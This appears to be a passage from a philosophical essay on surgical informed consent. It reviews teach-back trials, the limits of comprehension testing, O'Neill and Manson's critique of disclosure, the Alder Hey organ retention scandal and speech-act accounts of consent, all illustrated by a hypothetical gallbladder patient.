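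*Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (Fink and colleagues, 2010) reports the largest trial of repeat back. The trial enrolled 575 patients at seven American veterans' hospitals before planned operations, including gallbladder removal. All of them went through a computer-based consent process, and half were randomly assigned to also recount what they had been told. Those patients scored 71.4 per cent on a comprehension test, against 68.2 per cent for the rest. The extra step took 2.6 minutes.

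The difference is statistically significant but small. The tests had about 25 questions, so repeat-back added less than one correct answer on average. The difference was larger among patients facing carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear an artery in the neck, who scored 73.4 per cent with repeat-back and 67.7 per cent without it.

*Patient Perceptions of Surgical Informed Consent*, a later analysis of the same trial, reports that patients in the repeat-back group could not sign until they had satisfactorily expressed the key elements. This makes the small gain more puzzling, because a doctor had judged that every one of these patients understood the main points, and they still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Perhaps the test covered much more than the key elements, or busy doctors accepted rather vague answers.

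Seely and colleagues got a larger effect in a much smaller study. Thirty-four volunteers played patients with gallstones, and student doctors played the surgeons. The teach-back group averaged 8.35 on a ten-question quiz, and the control group averaged 7.38. Teach-back added about two and a half minutes, and the teach-back volunteers also reported more trust in the surgeon.

The quiz was true or false, so guessing inflated both groups' raw scores. If people either know an answer or guess at random, someone who knows *k* of the ten answers will score *k* + (10 − *k*)/2 on average. On this rough model, the control group knew about 4.8 answers and the teach-back group about 6.7, a difference of nearly two answers, compared with about one in the raw scores. But people don't only guess at random. Only five of the 34 correctly said that diarrhoea or altered stools are common after the operation,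 far fewer than random guessing would produce, and all five were in the teach-back group.

We can't tell from this study whether teach-back changes patients' decisions, because the researchers had instructed the volunteers to consent. A patient who understands the risks after teach-back might well refuse or ask to wait, and that would arguably be the best evidence that teach-back works.

Other research generally supports this. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a systematic review in which interactive methods, especially those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to work best, although the review found few surgical trials of teach-back. It also cites a 2021 survey in which only 17 per cent of trainee doctors in internal medicine said they routinely used teach-back when discharging patients. Two and a half minutes is short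 for one patient but adds up to 25 minutes for a surgeon with ten patients on a list, which may be why the method remains uncommon despite fairly good evidence for it.

### What the tests measure

"Understanding" in these studies covers several different abilities. Recall is producing a fact without help, as Irene's sister asked her to do. Recognition is picking the fact out when someone offers it. Irene might have failed to recall the risk of bile duct injury but recognized it if her sister had asked, "Could they damage your bile duct?" Understanding in a fuller sense is being able to explain the fact or use it, for example by saying that an injured duct could mean another operation. Appreciation is seeing that this could happen to her, not only to patients in general.

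How much patients appear to understand depends partly on how they are tested. Tam and colleagues found that participants did worse on several items, including the purpose of the study and naming a risk, when researchers used open-ended questions instead of fixed answers. Fixed-answer questions can overstate knowledge because they supply part of the answer, while open-ended questions can understate it because some people know more than they can easily put into words. People can also learn the answers from the test itself. In one of the trials that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed, elderly volunteers who repeated the same quiz until they got it right scored 89 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others. They may have understood the study better or only learned the answers to the quiz.

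Asking patients whether they understand is a worse measure of understanding than any of these tests. In the Argentine study, 51.4 per cent rated their own knowledge as high, but only 14.3 per cent scored high when tested. Emanuel and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of readers felt well informed whichever form they had read, even though readers of one form got a third of the answers wrong.

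Consent depends on what the patient knew when she decided, but most tests come later, when she may have forgotten some of it. If 80 per cent of patients understood a risk when they signed and a quarter of those then forgot it, only 60 per cent will know it when tested later. One Canadian study in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review questioned people between two months and five years after they had consented, and found that between 13 and 49 per cent understood placebo, depending on the trial. Some of the rest had probably understood it once. *Piloting an ICU follow-up clinic* reports interviews with former intensive-care patients and their relatives, several of whom felt they had been well informed but could not remember the consent conversation at all.

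People often remember a decision long after they have forgotten the reasons for it, so a patient who has forgotten the information may still have used it. Irene might have listened to the list, thought that everything on it sounded rare and that she would rather be rid of the pain, and then forgotten the details. She would fail her sister's test even though she had used the information. A test given after the operation can also overstate what a patient understood when she signed, because having the operation taught her some of what it involves.

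Researchers can reduce these problems by testing early and by letting people look things up. An Italian study of people with multiple sclerosis let participants search the consent document for the answers. Everyone found the right answer to one question about risk, but only 6.9 per cent did for another. Such a test measures whether people can find and use the information in the form, with little reliance on memory. This is closer to what they need when they are deciding at home with the form in front of them.

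Forgetting can't explain all the low scores. The START participants took their test right after signing, and nearly a fifth still missed the question about randomisation. In a South African vaccine trial, parents answered questions within an hour of the consent process, and only 51.3 per cent understood the benefits.

### What low scores leave open

Most of the people in these studies had agreed to take part, usually in writing, but a large minority did not understand important facts about what they had agreed to. A hospital that has only Irene's signature therefore has little reason to conclude that she understood the risks.

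It is harder to say how many of these people understood enough, because few studies define what counts as enough. *Patient knowledge of surgical informed consent and shared decision-making process*, a review of Ethiopian studies, classed patients as having poor knowledge if they scored below the mean. By that standard, unless everyone gets the same score, some patients will have poor knowledge however well their surgeons explain things. In *Reforming Informed Consent to Include Comprehension*, Koch (2024) argues that American law should require that patients actually comprehend the risks, benefits and alternatives, but admits that comprehension "can be complex to reliably measure". To apply such a rule, a court would need a threshold for adequate comprehension, which researchers have not yet provided.

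Even experts who agree on what people must understand before consenting may be unwilling to exclude those who don't understand it. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel that settled on a set of facts people must understand to validly consent to giving samples to a biobank, a store of tissue and data for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants still did not understand at least one of these facts after reviewing the material and retaking the test. On several items, more than 30 per cent of the panel were unwilling to exclude the people who had failed. Many could not reconcile this reluctance with their own views about consent, and some wondered whether people need to be told more than they need to understand.

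## Why fuller disclosure does not produce fuller consent

When patients agree to operations without knowing the risks, Manson and O'Neill think it is mostly a mistake to respond by telling them more. They argue that this response relies on a misleading picture of what it is to inform someone, that consent covers less than people usually assume, and that nobody can give a complete description of an operation. The three arguments are independent.

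### Information as a parcel

People often talk about information as something that doctors give, leaflets contain and patients take in. In *How to rethink informed consent*, a chapter of their 2007 book, Manson and O'Neill call this the conduit/container model, in which information is stuff held in one place and moved to another. They object that this model draws attention to the message and away from the act of communicating.

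The idea comes from the linguist Michael Reddy's essay *The conduit metaphor* (1993), first published in 1979. Joe Grady, also a linguist, explains in *The “Conduit Metaphor” Revisited* that Reddy built the essay around instructors' comments on student papers. An instructor might complain that a thought was buried in dense paragraphs, or that the words carried little meaning. Phrases like these describe a writer putting thoughts into words, the words carrying them to the reader, and the reader taking them out.

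Reddy suggested a different picture, in which people live in walled plots and can send each other drawings but nothing else. Alex, whose plot is full of trees, invents a wooden rake and sends a drawing of it to Bob. Bob's plot is rocky, so he makes the head out of stone. The stone rake is so heavy that he decides the tool must be for digging up rocks, and he ends up with a pickaxe. The drawing reaches Bob intact, and he uses it sensibly.

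When Irene's surgeon says "bile duct injury", he is thinking of a second operation and perhaps months of illness. Irene has to work out what he means from what she already knows. If she has never heard of a bile duct, she may imagine something no worse than a bruise.

Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue in an earlier chapter, *Information and communication*, that informing is a kind of action, which can succeed or fail by its own standards. The surgeon might mumble, use words Irene can't follow, or pick a moment when she is too frightened to listen, and nobody could detect these failures by reading the form. In *Informing and communicating*, they attribute the problem to thinking of information as "quasi-spatial semantic stuff", detached from what anyone does.

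Suppose a surgeon leaves a consent form on a patient's bed and comes back later for her signature. If informing her only means delivering information, he has informed her, because the form listed the risks and she received it. If she then turns out to know nothing about them, the hospital will naturally conclude that the form contained too little information and print a longer one.

Grady reports that Reddy worried the conduit metaphor put too much responsibility on speakers and encouraged listeners to be passive. In a hospital, it can relieve both sides of responsibility, since the patient waits for the information to arrive and the doctor's job is done once he has sent it.

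The parcel picture is partly right. A surgeon can't communicate a risk that neither he nor the form mentions, and a written list is something an auditor can check and a patient can take home. Nasiadka notes in *Is the Conduit Metaphor a Really Wrong Metaphor* that the metaphor theorists George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who built on Reddy's work, thought the picture fitted certain typical situations well. Telling Irene "Your operation is at eight" is probably one of them, because she and the surgeon both know what an operation is and how to read a clock, so she has almost nothing to work out.

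The metaphor also may not show what people believe about communication. Grady points out that people say tree rings contain the story of a region, or that a detective got information out of a shoeprint, although nobody is communicating in either case. And English speakers don't say that they opened an essay and found the contents clear, as they might if they thought of essays as parcels. He suggests that the phrases come from several more general metaphors, such as thinking of the parts of anything as its contents. He also mentions Claudia Brugman's objection that comments on student papers are too unusual a sample to show that the metaphor is widespread or harmful.

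A doctor who says that a leaflet "contains" the risks may still know that patients have to make sense of it, so what institutions do is better evidence for Manson and O'Neill's diagnosis than how doctors talk. An auditor who counts the risks printed on forms, or a court that presumes disclosure from a signature, treats delivering information as if it were informing the patient. The GMC, by contrast, tells doctors to check what patients have understood, which would be pointless if patients understood information just by being given it. The conduit/container model therefore describes forms and audits better than the best official guidance.

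### Consent to a description

Even a patient who understands every word may consent to less than her doctor thinks. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, classifies consent as a propositional attitude, a state like believing or hoping that is always directed at a description of the world. Such attitudes are opaque, so Irene can believe that the surgeon will take out her gallbladder without believing that he will perform a cholecystectomy, if she doesn't know the word, though they are the same operation.

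The opacity of consent means that consent to an act under one description does not carry over to its other descriptions, implications or consequences. Two inferences that people make all the time are therefore invalid:

- Irene consents to A, and A logically implies B, so she consents to B.
- Irene consents to A, and A causes C, so she consents to C.

In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), O'Neill expresses this by saying that consent is not transitive. Logicians would more often say that it is not closed under implication. Both mean that if Irene does not see the link between A and B, she may agree to one and not the other.

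O'Neill gives two examples from genetic testing. In one, someone agrees to a diagnostic test without understanding what a positive result would mean, and so has not consented to receiving the bad news. In the other, a young person tests positive for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, which may reveal that a parent who still has no symptoms will develop it. The young person agreed to a test on herself, and the parent may have chosen not to know.

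One way to close such gaps is to say that patients give tacit or implied consent to whatever follows from what they agreed to. O'Neill objects that this suggests people consent to everything they don't actively refuse. A patient may say nothing because she hasn't noticed, is tired, or is afraid of what would happen if she refused.

### Tissue and organs at Alder Hey

O'Neill's main example is a British scandal. In September 1999 Robert Anderson, a professor who studied the anatomy of children's hearts, testified at an inquiry into heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. According to the Los Angeles Times' *British Stunned by Harvest of Organs at a Children’s Hospital*, he said that at least nine hospitals had kept more than 8,000 children's hearts for study. The largest collection was at Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool. Some parents there had consented to the removal of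 tissue after their child's death. When they learned that the hospital had taken whole organs, they objected that they had never agreed to that.

O'Neill argues that the parents were right "as a point of logic" that they had not given the hospital permission to take organs. Although organs consist of tissue, the parents could consent to the removal of tissue without consenting to what it implied.

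They were right, but for a simpler reason. Taking an organ involves taking tissue, but tissue can be taken without taking a whole organ. The form would therefore cover organs only if it gave permission to take any tissue at all, and parents who thought of tissue as small samples did not read it that way. The case better illustrates another point in O'Neill's 2001 paper, that consent to a general description does not extend to every more specific act that fits it.

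The problem is also partly that people use the same word to mean different things. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Interim Report* found no definition of "tissue" or "organ" in the relevant statutes. Some people had come to use "tissue" for anything from a thin section to a whole heart, while most people would not call a heart "tissue". To avoid confusion, the inquiry adopted the term "human material", which covers everything from cells to amputated limbs. That term works in a report that explains it, but on a consent form parents would learn even less from it than they did from "tissue".

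The claims against Alder Hey settled in 2003, but similar claims against other hospitals went to trial. In *AB & Ors v Leeds Teaching Hospital NHS Trust*, Mr Justice Gage (2004) examined in detail the consent given by Rosina Harris's father. Rosina was born very prematurely in October 1995 and died three days later. Her father signed a form agreeing to a post-mortem that might involve "retention of tissue for laboratory study". He testified that he took "tissue" to mean small samples. The pathologist removed Rosina's brain, heart, lungs and spinal cord, and she was cremated without them. Her parents found out in 2001.

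Mr Harris said he had told the consultant, Dr Clifford, that samples were fine but that Rosina had to come back whole. Dr Clifford could not remember the conversation and did not think he would have completed the form as he did if anyone had set that condition. Gage believed Mr Harris and thought Dr Clifford had probably taken "whole" to mean that the body would look complete and unmarked. If so, each man misunderstood a word the other had used, and both left thinking they had agreed.

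One more sentence of disclosure would have helped here. No parent would confuse "We may need to keep her heart and brain for some months" with taking a sample. Gage found that the Harrises would still have agreed to the post-mortem, because they badly wanted to know whether a future child might have the same condition. But they would have delayed the funeral or, more probably, asked for the organs back to bury later.

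Much of what happened at Alder Hey had little to do with the meaning of words, and a clearer form would not have stopped a pathologist who ignored the law. *What have we learnt from the Alder Hey affair?*, an editorial on the official inquiry, reports that the pathologist removed thousands of organs without consent and stored them unexamined. The inquiry also found flagrant violations of the Human Tissue Act 1961 and evasive attitudes towards bereaved parents. The Health Secretary told Parliament that many of the hospital's 2,000 or more children's hearts were obtained without consent (Hansard, 2001).

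The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry explains that the 1961 Act required only that relatives not object to a hospital post-mortem. Parents had no say when a coroner ordered one.

### Does consent have to cover consequences?

Opacity looks more troubling for causal consequences, because every operation has some that the patient hasn't thought of. Suppose Irene has loose stools for months after gallbladder surgery. She never consented to that, in O'Neill's sense. But the surgeon needed her permission to operate, and she gave it, so it seems odd to say that he lacked permission for something. Similarly, someone who lends a friend her car for a long trip has permitted the trip and can't complain that she never agreed to the wear on the tyres.

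Keeping a child's heart is different because it is a further act, which someone decided to do and could have asked about. The opacity of consent is a serious problem when a doctor treats consent to one act as permission for another. If the patient permitted the act but didn't know about some of its effects, the complaint is usually that the doctor should have warned her. English law similarly distinguishes permission for an operation from the duty to disclose its risks, as *Chatterton v Gerson* shows.

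O'Neill could answer that some consequences are so closely tied to an act that a patient who doesn't know of them hardly knows what she is agreeing to. For example, a woman might agree to a hysterectomy without realising that she will never be able to carry a child. This is a fair point, but it only gives doctors a reason to mention the consequences that would change what the patient takes the operation to be, not all of them.

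### Descriptions without end

If consent covers only what was described, one might try to describe the procedure more fully. Irene agreed to the removal of her gallbladder. The surgeon could add that he will work through several small cuts, inflate her abdomen with carbon dioxide, and close the duct with metal clips. He could also tell her that a trainee will hold the camera, how experienced the trainee is, and who will take over if the trainee gets tired. All of these details may be true, and any of them might matter to somebody.

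O'Neill argues that disclosure has no natural end, since anyone can expand a description further. Opacity makes the problem worse because each new detail has its own implications and consequences, and if consent does not extend to them, the surgeon has to explain them too. This regress of specificity makes complete, wholly specific consent impossible, even for a patient with perfect concentration and a surgeon with ample time.

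Patients run out of attention quickly. Suppose a form lists fourteen risks, and each can be explained by three further facts, each of those by three more, and so on. The first round of explanation adds 42 facts, the second 126 and the third 378. At ten seconds per fact, the third round alone would take over an hour.

A very detailed consent form overwhelms patients, who may understand less than they would from a shorter one, but a very general form may not describe the act well enough to permit it. The form that Mr Harris signed erred towards vagueness. It also mentioned removing tissue "for medical education and research, as appropriate", which leaves someone else to decide what is appropriate. O'Neill accepts that long lists of specific statements may have a place in recruiting people for research, and that they reassure administrators worried about lawsuits. But she thinks they backfire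 if patients or doctors come to see consent as ticking boxes.

Rules that protect patients can make informed consent more demanding. O'Neill was writing about databases that might hold large amounts of genetic data on each person. To consent to one of these, people would have to understand what the data might reveal, who could use it and what safeguards applied, so each new safeguard would give them more to understand.

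O'Neill proposed that the public first approve a system for holding and using data, and that individuals then consent to a limited number of things within it. An Icelandic project that linked health, genetic and genealogical records used a similar process, although critics objected to how it sought public approval. In the discussion after her 2003 paper, O'Neill also said it seemed absurd to insist on specific consent for research on anonymised data. She thought general consent should be enough with proper safeguards.

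Dividing the work makes the individual's decision manageable, but it depends on the institutions being trustworthy. O'Neill recognised this and wanted people to have simple ways to check that their data had been handled as they had agreed. The parents at Alder Hey had no such check, and many learned what had happened only because a professor mentioned it at an inquiry into another hospital.

### Can better forms repair the practice?

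A reformer could accept most of this and reply that it counts only against bad disclosure. Hospitals could cut the legal boilerplate, write in plain English, put the important facts first and test the result on patients. Some of these changes work. In Emanuel's experiment, readers of the simpler, medium-length form understood more than readers of the original.

Manson and O'Neill think improving consent forms has limited potential because the aim is still to tell patients everything relevant, explicitly. With that aim, a well-written form fails for the same reason as a badly written one. A better form also does not ensure that anyone reads or explains it. Testing Treatments' *Rethinking informed consent* quotes their hope that the "juggernaut of informed consent requirements" will be "reformed and reduced".

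Manson and O'Neill are right about the aim but probably too pessimistic about forms. The readers in Emanuel's experiment had no doctor to talk to, and the gain came entirely from changing the text. Teach-back is harder to count as evidence for either side. It reforms existing practice and seems to improve understanding, but it does so by making the surgeon and patient talk to each other, which is what Manson and O'Neill wanted.

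The philosopher Tom Dougherty, in a 2020 article quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Interdisciplinary Activities*, warns that if no feasible reform would ensure comprehension, insisting on it would rule out valuable treatment and research. The studies so far support his premise, since no method has brought every patient to an adequate understanding. But a form that helps a tenth more patients understand the main risk is worth having, even if it could never justify a rule that every patient must understand it.

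### Where disclosure can stop

Because of the regress, no disclosure can be complete, but a short one may still be good enough. O'Neill does not deny this, and she recommends starting with a limited amount of accurate and relevant information and letting patients ask for more. The difficulty is deciding which facts to include at the start.

In *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice*, Chwang notes that researchers sometimes have to disclose considerably more than clinicians, and argues that what someone must disclose depends on what the patient or subject needs to know to make a decision. This test stops the regress at a sensible place. Irene does not need to know what the clips are made of unless she is allergic to the metal, but she does need to know that the surgeon may have to switch to open surgery, because that could mean a much longer recovery.

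Taken literally, Chwang's test requires too little. People can make decisions with almost no information, and Irene could not name a risk after making hers. The test therefore needs a standard for deciding well enough. People will disagree about exactly where that standard lies, but it would still be usable, unlike a standard of completeness, which nobody could ever meet.

The law already works roughly this way. *Montgomery* requires doctors to disclose material risks, *McCulloch* allows them to leave out treatments they reasonably consider unsuitable, and the GMC does not expect them to mention every possible complication. None of these rules requires a complete description, so the regress is an objection to the habit of adding another line to the form whenever something goes wrong, not to the rules themselves.

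A short disclosure is still opaque in O'Neill's sense. If the surgeon tells Irene only that he may have to switch to open surgery, she may not realise that this could keep her off work for weeks. He can guess which implications most patients would want pointed out, and a hospital can print those. But suppose Irene looks after her father and lifts him out of bed every morning. She would then care more about how soon she can lift things again than about most of the fourteen risks, and the surgeon would probably find that out only by asking her.

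## How a consent transaction works

When Irene says yes to her surgeon, she is giving him permission rather than describing something. He may now cut her open, which would have been an assault before she agreed. Philosophers use the term "speech acts" for the things people do by speaking, such as promising, warning, ordering, asking a question or telling someone a fact.

Bioethics Today's *A Rejection of “Applied Ethics”* credits J. L. Austin, John Searle and H. P. Grice with rejecting, in the mid-twentieth century, the view that language only transmits ideas from a speaker to a hearer. What someone does by speaking also depends on who says it, to whom and in what circumstances. In the paper's example, an official who says "I now pronounce you husband and wife" marries the couple in the right setting, but not at the rehearsal.

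*Permissive consent* (Manson, 2016) explains Austin's test for verbs of this kind, which is whether a speaker can put "hereby" in front of them. "I hereby consent" and "I hereby promise" are normal English, but "I hereby understand" is not, because nobody comes to understand something by saying so. If a patient signs under the words "I consent to the operation and understand its risks", she can consent by signing, but signing can't make her understand the risks.

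Manson and O'Neill call their alternative to the conduit/container model the agency model because it starts from what people do when they communicate. The main communicative norms for a consent transaction are that what each side says must be intelligible to the other, relevant to the patient's decision, accurate, and honest. Accuracy and honesty are separate norms, since a surgeon can misremember a figure without meaning to deceive, or pick out true facts in order to mislead.

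Reviewing Manson and O'Neill's book in *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill*, Lerner (2008) complained that it contains almost no case studies, which makes it hard to tell how they would apply their ideas. Irene's operation can serve as a case study.

### The exchange

Suppose the surgeon comes to Irene's bed an hour earlier and pulls up a chair. The figures he gives her here are invented.

"I'd like your permission to take out your gallbladder this morning," the surgeon says. "I'd do it through four small cuts, and it should stop the attacks of pain. In about 5 people out of 100, I can't finish safely that way and have to make one long cut instead. That means several days in hospital and six weeks without lifting anything heavy. In about 1 out of 300, the tube that carries bile from the liver gets damaged, and that can mean another big operation. You could also leave the gallbladder where it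 is, but the attacks would probably come back." He then asks the patient what she would tell her sister, to check whether he has explained it properly.

Irene says her gallbladder is coming out, there's a small chance of a bigger cut or a damaged tube, and she'll be sore for a few days. "Longer than that with the bigger cut," the surgeon says, and repeats the part about six weeks. Irene tells him she lifts her father out of bed every morning. He says somebody else should do that for two weeks, even with the small cuts. She rings her sister, who agrees to come for as long as it takes. "All right, go ahead," Irene says, "and make the long cut if you have to." He tells her she can change her mind until she is asleep.

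### Asking

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a consent transaction one person consents to another's doing something to her, under a certain description. The surgeon's first sentence supplies all of these elements. The main norm at this step is intelligibility, since Irene has to be able to tell that he is asking and what he is asking for.

Suppose the surgeon had said, "We've got you down for a lap chole at eight, OK?" Irene has never heard the phrase, assumes it's another scan, and says OK. He was accurate and honest, but the transaction fails because she hasn't agreed to surgery. If he had said, "Your gallbladder's coming out at eight, OK?", she would have known what he was going to do, but she might have taken it as an announcement and said OK only to show that she had heard him. If she didn't know she could say no, this transaction fails too, and the surgeon can't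 tell from her "OK" whether she knew.

Some patients request treatment themselves. In the discussion after O'Neill's 2003 paper, Margaret Turner-Warwick suggested that doctors should speak of an "informed request" for treatments that could do damage, such as surgery, since the patient is in effect requesting treatment. This might encourage trust, but it doesn't quite fit Irene, who asked for the pain to stop and was then offered an operation by the surgeon. Even a patient who asks for a particular operation needs someone to tell her what it involves. The encyclopedia describes the same structure whether the patient or the doctor starts the transaction.

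### Telling and checking

All four norms apply when the surgeon explains the operation, and he can breach any one of them while meeting the others.

Suppose he leaves out the six weeks and talks about the metal clips instead. Everything he says is true and Irene understands it, but it isn't relevant to her. She has a complaint about how he asked, though calling the transaction a failure would be too strong, because she knew he was going to remove her gallbladder and she let him.

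*Advance research directives* (Heinrichs 2021) offers a useful standard for what is relevant. Doctor and patient need a shared understanding of how the act will affect the patient, but not necessarily of the act itself. The standard suits Irene as well as the people Heinrichs needs it for, who agree before dementia sets in to join studies that nobody has designed yet. They can't be told the details because there are none yet.

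Suppose he tells her that only 1 person in 100 needs the long cut, when the true figure is 5 in 100. He may have misremembered, or he may have knowingly lowered the figure because he doesn't want her to postpone. Either way, Irene ends up with the same false belief, says the same yes and signs the same form. But if he made an honest mistake, it seems that she gave permission and that he should have checked his figures. If he lied, he can hardly use her permission as a defence. This difference is hard to explain if consent is only a record, or only a state of the patient's mind, because both are the same in the two cases.

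O'Neill is stricter about mistakes. She argues that consent may be misdirected, and so fail to justify anything, whenever the description of the act is wrong or "economical with the truth". This is plausible for large errors. If 60 people in 100 needed the long cut, the surgeon would have described the wrong operation, however sincerely. With an error of four in 100, the operation is still recognisably the one the surgeon described.

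A surgeon can also mislead with a true statement. "None of my last ten patients needed the long cut" may well be accurate, because if 5 in 100 patients need it, there is about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten in a row will not. Irene learns almost nothing about her risk from the remark. If the surgeon makes it to stop her worrying, knowing that the risk is higher than it sounds, he breaches the norm of honesty.

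Next he checks how she has taken his explanation. Lerner notes that a patient may respond with scepticism or misunderstanding, or draw new conclusions. Irene had concluded that she would be sore for a few days whichever cut he made. If she had understood him correctly, skipping the check would not have made her consent any worse, but he would have had less reason to rely on it. She had misunderstood, so without the check he would have operated on a woman who expected to be lifting her father by the weekend. He also learned from the check about her father, which he could not have looked up.

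### Saying yes, and what follows

Manson explains the yes itself with a distinction from the philosopher David Enoch. If someone tells a friend that the rain has stopped, the friend now has a reason to put down her umbrella, but only because she already preferred not to carry it in dry weather. An order is different. When a colonel orders a soldier to attack, the soldier has a reason to attack because the colonel meant to give him one and he recognised this. Manson argues that consent changes reasons in the way that an order does, or more exactly in the way that cancelling an order does. Applied to Irene, his account goes like this:

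1. She intends to remove the surgeon's reason not to operate on her.
2. She intends him to recognise this intention.
3. She intends the change to depend on his recognising it.
4. She does something aimed at fulfilling these intentions, such as saying "go ahead".

A patient can consent with a nod as well as with words. If she says nothing as the surgeon starts wheeling her to theatre, he has her permission only if she means him to take her silence as a yes. He doesn't have it if he gets her yes by threatening to stop her painkillers. O'Neill describes consent as defeasible, which means that any number of circumstances may undermine what looks like consent, and nobody can list them all in advance.

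Irene should be honest too, but an insincere yes still counts as consent. In one of Manson's examples, a woman tries to please her boss by telling him he can ride her vintage motorcycle, which she believes won't start. It starts, and he rides it. He hasn't wronged her, whatever she privately thought. An insincere refusal also counts. If Irene wants the operation but tells the surgeon "not today" because her sister is listening and disapproves, he must not operate.

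Manson also imagines a surgeon who thanks a patient for her signed form and promises to take it into account when he considers whether he may treat her. The reply is absurd because the patient has the final say on that question. It would be sensible if consent were just evidence about her state of mind.

Once Irene consents, the surgeon may operate, but only in the way he described, and he remains answerable for what he told her. She can't complain that he cut her, though she can still stop him before the anaesthetic takes effect. Her consent also affects third parties, who, as Heinrichs points out, no longer have an obligation or even a right to intervene. A theatre nurse who would have had to stop the surgeon if Irene were unwilling may now hand him the scalpel.

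Heinrichs adds that consent always goes to a particular person or group. Irene's surgeon told her "I'd do it". If a colleague she has never heard of operates instead, that colleague has her permission only if she took "I" to mean the surgical team. Many patients probably would take it that way, but one who had chosen her surgeon carefully would not.

### More information on request, and a way out

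In a 2003 paper, O'Neill proposes that patients start with a limited amount of accurate and relevant information, have easy ways to get more, and be able to withdraw their consent. She thinks the aim of seeking consent is to avoid deceiving or coercing people, and her proposal lets patients check for themselves that nobody is doing either.

The short first explanation gives Irene something she can take in and test. She can then get more detail from fact sheets, leaflets, conversations and, if it is handled with care, counselling, and she has time to absorb it. If the surgeon tells her that he rarely needs the long cut, she can check that he isn't deceiving her by asking how rarely and comparing his answer with a leaflet. She can also tell that nobody is coercing her if she can withdraw by saying "I'd rather wait" and the staff simply cancel the operation.

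O'Neill argues that even a patient who asks for nothing more has judged that she knows enough to decide, and so is not deceived. That depends on what the first layer contains. As *Montgomery* showed, patients can't ask about risks they have never heard of, and Irene would not have asked about six weeks without lifting if the surgeon had said only that recovery varies. The first layer therefore has to mention each important subject, even if it leaves out the details. The layers also need to be somewhat independent, because a leaflet written by the surgeon will probably repeat his mistakes.

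Withdrawal works better for some treatments than others. O'Neill says that a patient can refuse further chemotherapy but can't have her appendix put back. For an operation, the check works only beforehand, so it matters a good deal when the surgeon asks. Some of the Ethiopian women in the study by Ferede and colleagues were already on the operating table when they were asked. The patient also has to know that she can withdraw, and four in five of the patients surveyed in Jimma thought they could not. Telling Irene that she can change her mind until she is asleep takes a few seconds and lets her use the check.

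### Is consent a state of mind or an act?

In her papers of 2001 and 2003, O'Neill treated consent as an attitude towards a description, like belief, hope or desire. In their 2007 book, she and Manson treat it as something people seek and give through speech acts. These accounts don't obviously fit together. People can believe something without telling anyone, so if consent is like belief, Irene could consent the night before surgery by silently deciding to go ahead. If it is a speech act, she consents only when she tells the surgeon.

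O'Neill's comparison of consent with belief was never exact. Even in 2003, she wrote of people giving and rescinding consent, but people do not give or rescind beliefs.

Some philosophers accept silent consent. Manson discusses Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander, who hold that a person consents by an act in her own mind, and that speaking only tells other people about it. Defenders of this view compare consent to abandoning a bag at an airport. Once the owner decides not to go back for it, taking it doesn't wrong her, even if she told nobody. Manson replies that the owner has given up her claim to the bag altogether, whereas consent allows particular people to do particular things. He also argues that the intentions involved in consent can't be carried out in the mind alone, so Irene can't be trying to get the surgeon to recognise something if all she does is think.

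Still, consent doesn't depend on the surgeon noticing it. In another of Manson's examples, the motorcycle's owner leaves a note telling a friend to take it for a spin, and the friend takes it without seeing the note. The friend is to blame for not asking but hasn't wronged the owner. Similarly, if Irene had written "long cut is fine" on her form and the surgeon had made the cut without reading it, he would have had her permission without knowing it. She would have done her part, although the transaction between them would have been incomplete.

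Manson's argument seems right only about the giving of permission, because a decision and a description still have to come from the patient's mind.

Irene decides to permit some acts and not others. O'Neill's argument about opacity requires only this, because speech acts are directed at descriptions too. A man who promises to bring the wine hasn't promised to spend forty pounds, even if the wine will cost that much. The two accounts can therefore be combined. Irene's decision settles what she is willing to permit, and she permits it by telling the surgeon.

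The combination leaves a problem when the decision and the words don't match. Rosina Harris's father said that his daughter had to come back whole, and the doctor probably thought he meant that her body should look complete. If what the father permitted depends on his own understanding, the hospital had no permission to keep her organs, and the doctor didn't know that. If it depends on what the doctor could reasonably take him to mean, the hospital might have had permission for something the father never accepted. Manson leaves open how to determine the scope of an act of consent. In practice, the doctor could have asked whether "whole" included her heart.

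### Are the norms too hard to meet?

The philosopher Emma Bullock objected in 2010 that Manson and O'Neill's theory of communication is too intricate for consent to meet its demands easily. They had rejected the disclosure model partly because hospitals can rarely achieve what it requires. If the communicative norms are just as hard to satisfy, they have replaced one impossible standard with another. (Bullock also argued that their account quietly relies on respect for autonomy, which concerns why consent matters and not how people give it.)

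An intricate theory can describe something people do easily. A full grammar of English is long and difficult, but small children speak the language. O'Neill's examples of everyday informed consent include borrowing a library book and buying a train ticket, which people manage without studying speech acts. The norms also have a stopping point, which full disclosure lacks. The surgeon's conversation with Irene would take a few minutes, not counting the call to her sister, and it meets all four norms reasonably well.

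Bullock's objection is stronger when applied to a whole hospital. O'Neill herself wrote in 2001 that the picture of one doctor talking to one patient is obsolete in much of medicine, where patients often feel like "bit-players in crowd scenes". Irene might see a family doctor, a clinic doctor, a nurse, an anaesthetist and a surgeon, and each might assume someone else had asked who lifts her father. She is also in pain and among strangers she doesn't want to offend. It is harder to be intelligible to someone in that position than to someone buying a train ticket.

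Hospitals would also find it hard to check whether their staff were meeting the norms, because an auditor would need to know about Irene's father to judge whether an explanation was relevant to her. So the norms are demanding but achievable for a surgeon, and much harder for a hospital to enforce as a rule.

### Does bioethics overrate content?

In 2025 Justin Clapp and three colleagues argued in the *American Journal of Bioethics* that bioethicists focus too much on what words describe and too little on what people do with them in a particular setting. They call the usual approach the representational view and their alternative the pragmatic view, after pragmatics, the study of how language works in context. *We Convey More Than We (Literally) Say*, by Batten, Wong and colleagues, had already described a small but growing bioethics literature that applied pragmatics to conversations between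 doctors and patients.

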